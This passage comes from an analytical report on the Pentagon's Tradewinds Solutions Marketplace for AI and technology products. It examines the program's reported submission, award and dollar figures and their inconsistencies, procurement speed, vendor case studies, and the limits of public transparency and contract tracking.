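The buying office can use the contract to require a trial on its own data before it pays for a full license, access to the records it needs to measure errors, and a new test whenever the vendor makes a major change to the model. The CDAO could help by listing, beside each video in the library, who has independently tested the product, for what use, and when. Many entries would probably be blank, which would be useful for a buyer to know.

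## What the program has produced, and what outsiders can check

By September 2026, vendors had submitted 4,509 videos to the Marketplace and 1,559 products were awardable, according to Tradewinds. The program valued the contracts awarded at $5.41 billion. None of these totals shows how many of the products are still in use.

The small firm with the drone-footage program shows how the totals could be misleading. Suppose its first video fails and its second passes. An Army office signs a contract that allows up to $5 million of work, spends $300,000 on a trial and drops the software after six months because the analysts prefer their old method. The totals would then include two submissions, one awardable product, one contract and possibly $5 million in awards, although the Army spent only $300,000 and no longer uses the software. Tradewinds publishes no figure for the number of products in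 lasting use.

### The program's own figures

Almost every available number comes from Tradewinds or the officials behind it. Evangelista gave the first-year figures from memory in her interview with Federal News Network and warned that they were approximate. Nextgov reported the April 2024 figures, and Tradewinds' *Year in Review FY2024* gives the September 2024 figures. The program posted later figures on its website.

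| Date | Videos submitted | Awardable | Contracts | Value | Time to contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Nearly 400 assessed | Over 150 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| April 2024 | Not given | 254 | 28, some still in process | Not given | Not given |
| September 2024 | 967 | 395 | 32 | Over $200 million | 51 days (average) |
| 2025 review | Not given | Not given | 80 | $1.753 billion | 45 days (median) |
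| September 2026 | 4,509 | 1,559 | Not given | $5.41 billion | Not given |

Some of these figures are inconsistent or unclear. In the foreword to the fiscal 2024 review, Evangelista counts 32 contracts, but the summary gives 32 as the number of organizations making awards. These could both be right only if each organization signed exactly one contract, but the CDAO bought from at least two companies. Tradewinds also does not say whether its 2025 figures of 80 awards and $1.753 billion cover that year or the whole period since 2022.

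Tradewinds also counts 221 "new entrants" in its 2025 review. The number probably includes companies that joined the Marketplace without selling anything, because with only 80 awards, they can hardly all have won a first Pentagon contract.

### How many videos pass, and how many products sell

About 38 percent of videos passed in the first year. The cumulative pass rate was 41 percent in September 2024 and 35 percent two years later. Between those two dates, vendors submitted 3,542 videos and the library gained 1,164 awardable products, a rate of about 33 percent.

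The panels may have become stricter, but the change could also come from how the videos were counted. Evangelista's figure covered only videos that a panel had assessed, so it left out any that staff had sent back for running too long. The later figures cover all submissions, which may include those overlong videos and others still waiting for a result.

The share of products eventually accepted may also be higher than the 35 percent acceptance rate. If every vendor failed twice and passed on the third attempt, the acceptance rate would be 33 percent even though every product was accepted.

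The data allow only a rough estimate of how many awardable products lead to a contract. In September 2024 there were 395 awardable products and 32 contracts, a ratio of about 8 percent. The April 2024 figures give 11 percent, but they include contracts not yet signed. Many products were also new to the library, so some may have led to contracts later.

No equally good estimate exists for 2026, because Tradewinds does not give a current number of contracts alongside its current number of products. Dividing the 80 awards in the 2025 review by the 1,559 products of September 2026 gives 5 percent. The actual share of products that have won a contract could be higher, since this figure leaves out contracts signed in 2026, or lower, since one product can win several contracts.

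Some vendors win repeatedly. In May 2026 Tradewinds listed 42 unclassified awards to 29 vendors. Palantir had seven. Scale AI had five, all for its Donovan product. Together the two companies held more than a quarter of the listed awards, though officials promote the program as a way in for newcomers.

The fiscal 2024 review gives a more flattering figure, that 88 percent of awards went to nontraditional contractors. Elsewhere it uses 88 percent as the share of winning companies that were nontraditional. Neither figure measures how much of the money those companies received. If seven nontraditional firms each won a $100,000 contract and one traditional contractor won $50 million, the nontraditional firms would have 88 percent of the awards and just over 1 percent of the money.

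### What the dollar totals include

The reported value of awards rose from over $200 million to $5.41 billion in two years. Tradewinds does not break the total down by contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the increase came from hundreds of ordinary purchases or a few enormous ones. It also does not explain whether the total is the money committed so far or the maximum that each contract allows.

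The 2025 figures work out to about $22 million per award, but large contracts probably raise that average considerably. One early contract was worth $50,000, and MetroStar, a technology contractor that praised the program in the fiscal 2024 review, put its total awards at $7.2 million.

Outside data are another reason for caution. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) found that the government committed $27 million in unclassified funds to Palantir through commercial solutions openings in fiscal 2025. That was 40 percent of the Pentagon's unclassified spending by this route, which implies a total of only about $68 million. Most of Palantir's share came from a $19.6 million CDAO award for the Hydrant project.

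These figures do not contradict the $1.753 billion in the 2025 review, because marketplace buyers can also use prototype agreements and other routes, and the program's total may include classified contracts and money that offices have not committed. The total does not show how much vendors have already received.

Even the program's own total of $1.753 billion is small beside the Pentagon's overall contract spending. The department's contracts came to $521 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). If offices had spent the program's entire total that year, it would have been about a third of 1 percent of the department's contract spending.

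### How long a purchase takes

Tradewinds measures speed by "procurement administrative lead time", the time an office needs to award a contract. It reported an average of 51 days for fiscal 2024 and a median of 45 days for 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because a few slow purchases can raise an average without changing the median.

In an ordinary purchase, this clock usually starts when the agency publishes its solicitation. A Marketplace buyer does not publish one, so the clock presumably starts when the office begins work on the purchase. The vendor waits longer because it must first get its video rated. If a firm submitted a video on June 10, got its rating on July 30, and heard at once from a buyer who took the median time, it would sign a contract around September 13. That is 95 days after submission, still far less than the 18 months the Pentagon cites for most newcomers'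 first contract.

The comparison favors the Marketplace, though, because the median covers only products that found a buyer. The drone firm could wait two years in the library without a call, and the median would not include that wait.

### From video to contract

Tradewinds describes several purchases in its fiscal 2024 review, but usually leaves out the price, the time taken or both.

The best-documented example of the program's speed is Palantir's sale of its AI Mission Command Platform to the Air Force's 607th Air and Space Operations Center, which plans and directs air operations for US Forces Korea. The purchase took 37 days. The center wanted the software to speed up "combined dynamic targeting", which broadly means working with an ally to strike targets that were not in the original plan. Tradewinds gives no price and does not mention a test of the software for this use. An outsider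 could not tell from the product's category in the library that the buyer wanted it for targeting.

The earlier steps are clearest in the case of Macro Solutions, which uses AI to modernize old software. The company decided to submit a video after attending a Tradewinds webinar. Within five days it learned that its product was under assessment, and three weeks later it received its awardable rating. An Air Force customer contacted the company within days, and it later won a contract. The rating came faster than one would expect from the usual monthly timetable, and few vendors are likely to hear from a customer so soon.

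In the third case, the seller was Gladstone AI, a small company using OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, wrote in the review that it signed a $50,000 Air Force contract through Tradewinds in late 2022. Gladstone had early access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and used it to build what Harris called the first GPT-4 app deployed in the Air Force. One of its apps drafted descriptions of what could go wrong in a flight test and what to do about it.

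Harris said the contract "closed fast" but gave no number of days. It is also unclear which video covered the work, because the two Gladstone products on the public list of winners are a training course and a tool for searching small-business research awards. The company may have used another part of Tradewinds for the apps, or the contract may have grown beyond the original pitch. The second would matter legally, because an awardable rating covers only the product in the video.

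The CDAO has been one of its own program's buyers. It bought from MetroStar, and one of its teams bought survey data from Morning Consult, a polling company that came to the Marketplace after the CDAO contacted it. These purchases are not improper, but they are weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a unit with no stake in the program's success.

### Which products last

Gladstone built five apps in a few months and threw away the first two. Harris presents this as a strength, since a small, flexible contract let the company learn what users needed before anyone spent much money. That is a fair argument. It also means that a program awarding many small contracts should expect a good number of them to fail, so a count of contracts is a poor guide to lasting use.

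Repeat awards are better evidence. Palantir's command platform appears three times on the list of winners, and Scale AI's Donovan appears five times. One office may have bought the same product more than once, or several offices may have bought it. Either would suggest that buyers found it useful, but the list does not identify the buyers.

Tradewinds' own writing assistant for contract officials, now called AcqBot, also went beyond a demonstration. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had an authority to operate at impact level 5 and was moving into trials in contracting offices. The approval did not yet show that the tool saved time.

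The program has also led to at least one comparative test. In August 2023 the CDAO used the Tradewinds website to invite companies to demonstrate platforms for developing AI. It received 55 responses and chose five platforms, from C3 AI, Figure Eight Federal, IBM, Palantir and Scale AI. Over ten months it ran them on a secure network with the same data and computing resources, and government developers judged them in four military scenarios.

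All five finalists met the CDAO's requirements. Passing the test is far better evidence than a video, but it does little to help a buyer choose among them, since they all passed. The full results would help more, but the CDAO offered them only to Pentagon organizations.

### Why vendors advertise the rating

Vendors announce their ratings because they cannot use the Marketplace to approach a buyer first. Tradewinds says officials can search by company name or video title, so it advises vendors to include the title in their marketing. With more than 1,500 products in the Marketplace, little-known firms have an obvious reason to do so.

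Tradewinds encourages press releases and gives each successful vendor a free "Awardable" graphic for its website and advertising. It asks to see drafts to make sure they represent its brand accurately. Universities also announce their ratings, as HIVE Lab, a research group at George Washington University, did in *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Awardable Status* (2025).

The panel does not run the software or grade its security, so it cannot have established some of what vendors claim about its rating. In a February 2026 release, MetaPhase quoted a statement that the rating "validates" the company's approach to software delivery as practical, usable and ready for government missions. AISquared told readers that awardable products meet the "highest standards of impact, scalability, and security".

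A rating also doesn't mean that a product has been sold, even when the vendor has sold something else. In September 2026, Edwards relayed NT Concepts' dual rating for its PLANK platform. The company was already on the list of contract winners in May, but the product listed there has a different title, "Operational AI/ML in Dynamic Mission Environments". A reader who saw both the announcement and the list could wrongly conclude that a military office had bought PLANK.

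### What the public can see

The Tradewinds website has two public lists. One, *TSM Awardable Companies*, gives the company, title and category of each awardable product. In June 2026 it included large firms such as IBM and Lockheed Martin, along with many small ones. It also included Google Public Sector, Google's division for government customers, with a product called "Google AI for Cyber Operations".

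Google therefore has an awardable product, which its own announcements had not confirmed. The entry does not show whether any office has bought it. In May 2026, the list of contract winners did not include Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, but it leaves out classified awards.

A company missing from the list of awardable products may still have one, because the CDAO's rules let vendors ask in writing not to appear. Vendors also choose their own titles, so a listing may not show what the product is. One entry is titled only "Arqit Inc. - Tradewinds Submission". The number of entries may also overstate the number of different products, since iZen ai has two entries with almost the same name for what seems to be one maintenance assistant.

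Outsiders cannot watch the videos or read the panel's assessments. The list of contract winners has no prices, buyers or dates. A journalist can request the contracts, but The Intercept had to sue for documents on the four large AI companies.

### Looking for the contracts in spending records

Outsiders could in principle fill some of these gaps from the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's main contract database. The Pentagon delays the release of its records there by 90 days for national security reasons, according to Bloomberg Government. A contract signed on September 13 would therefore appear in mid-December at the earliest.

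Matching a record to a video is harder. A small firm with one Pentagon contract may be easy to find, but Palantir has many military contracts, and anyone tracing its seven Marketplace awards would have no price or date to start from. Offices can also buy through ARI, the Marketplace's manager, instead of signing directly with the vendor. In that case the main record might name ARI as the contractor.

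A similar problem has affected agreements with consortia, groups of companies that share one agreement and divide the work. GAO's earlier report on consortia, *Other Transaction Agreements*, recommended that the Pentagon systematically track how much money each one receives. In July 2022 the department told its contracting offices to record both the consortium and the members doing the work. This was an improvement, but GAO found that the Pentagon had taken only some of the action needed.

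GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon does not track critical information that would help officials judge whether these agreements work as intended. The department records when a prototype agreement leads to a production agreement of the same type, but according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Finds DOD Lacks Data to Assess Effectiveness*, it has no process for recording when one leads to a standard contract.

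That omission may hide some of the program's successes. Many projects switch to standard contracts when production begins, partly because other transaction agreements give the government less oversight of a contractor's costs. If the Army tried the drone-footage program under a prototype agreement and then bought it for every base under a standard contract, the database could hold both records without linking them. Nobody, including the officials who run the Marketplace, could calculate how often a Marketplace trial leads to wide use.

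The database is also old. In 2025 GAO found that the General Services Administration, which runs it, had no plan or timeline for modernizing it and two other remaining legacy systems.

### Officials' names disappear from the website

In November 2026 it also became harder to find out who is responsible for the Pentagon's AI programs. The only officials still listed on the renamed CDAO's website were the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and its principal deputy, Andy Mapes.

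Vincent asked the Pentagon who was running the Maven Smart System, its flagship AI software for command and intelligence work. Spokespeople declined to confirm who directed the program or describe other senior positions. An anonymous source told her that Army Col. Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and suggested that several other senior roles were empty.

Savan Kong, a former Pentagon chief experience officer who now runs an AI start-up, accepted that new leaders reorganize offices. But he argued that the identity of Maven's director "isn't a minor detail", and that removing such information during a transition damages trust. A former military official warned that without transparency, people could misuse or misapply AI and create security problems.

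This criticism affects the Marketplace's vendors and buyers because the same office sets their rules, although none of it concerned the Marketplace directly. Tradewinds already withholds its assessors' names, and a vendor with a complaint now has less public information about the officials above those assessors.

### Should the videos be public?

There are good reasons to limit access. Each video is unclassified, but a foreign intelligence service that could watch all of them would learn what technology is on offer to the US military and which companies are worth hacking. Vendors might also explain less if competitors could watch. Keeping assessors anonymous protects them from lobbying and angry vendors.

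The case for secrecy is weaker for an individual video. It contains no trade secrets, the vendor can generally post it elsewhere, and Tradewinds itself publishes some top-scoring submissions. If a company claimed that its software never missed a vehicle, outside researchers and former customers might be better able to judge that claim than a panel of three.

Hiding prices and buyers makes sense for a classified program, or for a unit whose purchase would reveal a weakness. The case for it is much weaker when an ordinary office buys a travel assistant, especially when the contract will appear in a public database three months later.

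The Pentagon could publish more without opening the full library. Vendors could choose to make their videos public, just as they can now ask to stay off the list. Tradewinds could add the price, buyer and date to each unclassified award once the 90 days have passed. It could also report how many products are still in use a year after purchase, since taxpayers would learn more from that than from the total number of submissions.

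### Other marketplaces

Other agencies have copied the model without waiting for that evidence. Platform One, an Air Force software program, launched its version in September 2024, when Tradewinds had reported only 32 contracts. Platform One chose its own subject categories, such as cloud operations and platform security.

Pentagon organizations can also try this approach without building a library of videos. Through "Special Topics", an office publishes a problem and vendors answer with videos in the usual format. Tradewinds listed five such calls for fiscal 2024, on subjects that included flexible-fuel generators and detecting AI in computer programs. Each call starts from a buyer's need, so it avoids one weakness of the ordinary Marketplace.

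In July 2026 the model spread to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' research organization, according to *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026). IARPA's version closely resembles the Pentagon's. It collects videos each month until noon on the last day and assesses them the following month (IARPA, 2026).

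The Pentagon introduced a counter-drone marketplace in August 2026 for a different purpose. According to *Pentagon counterdrone task force has a new AI-powered marketplace* (Williams, 2026), the developers wanted to make foreign military sales more efficient. In these sales, the US government supplies weapons and equipment to other countries. The new marketplace suggests that the Pentagon likes online catalogs, but it is weaker evidence that the five-minute pitch is spreading.
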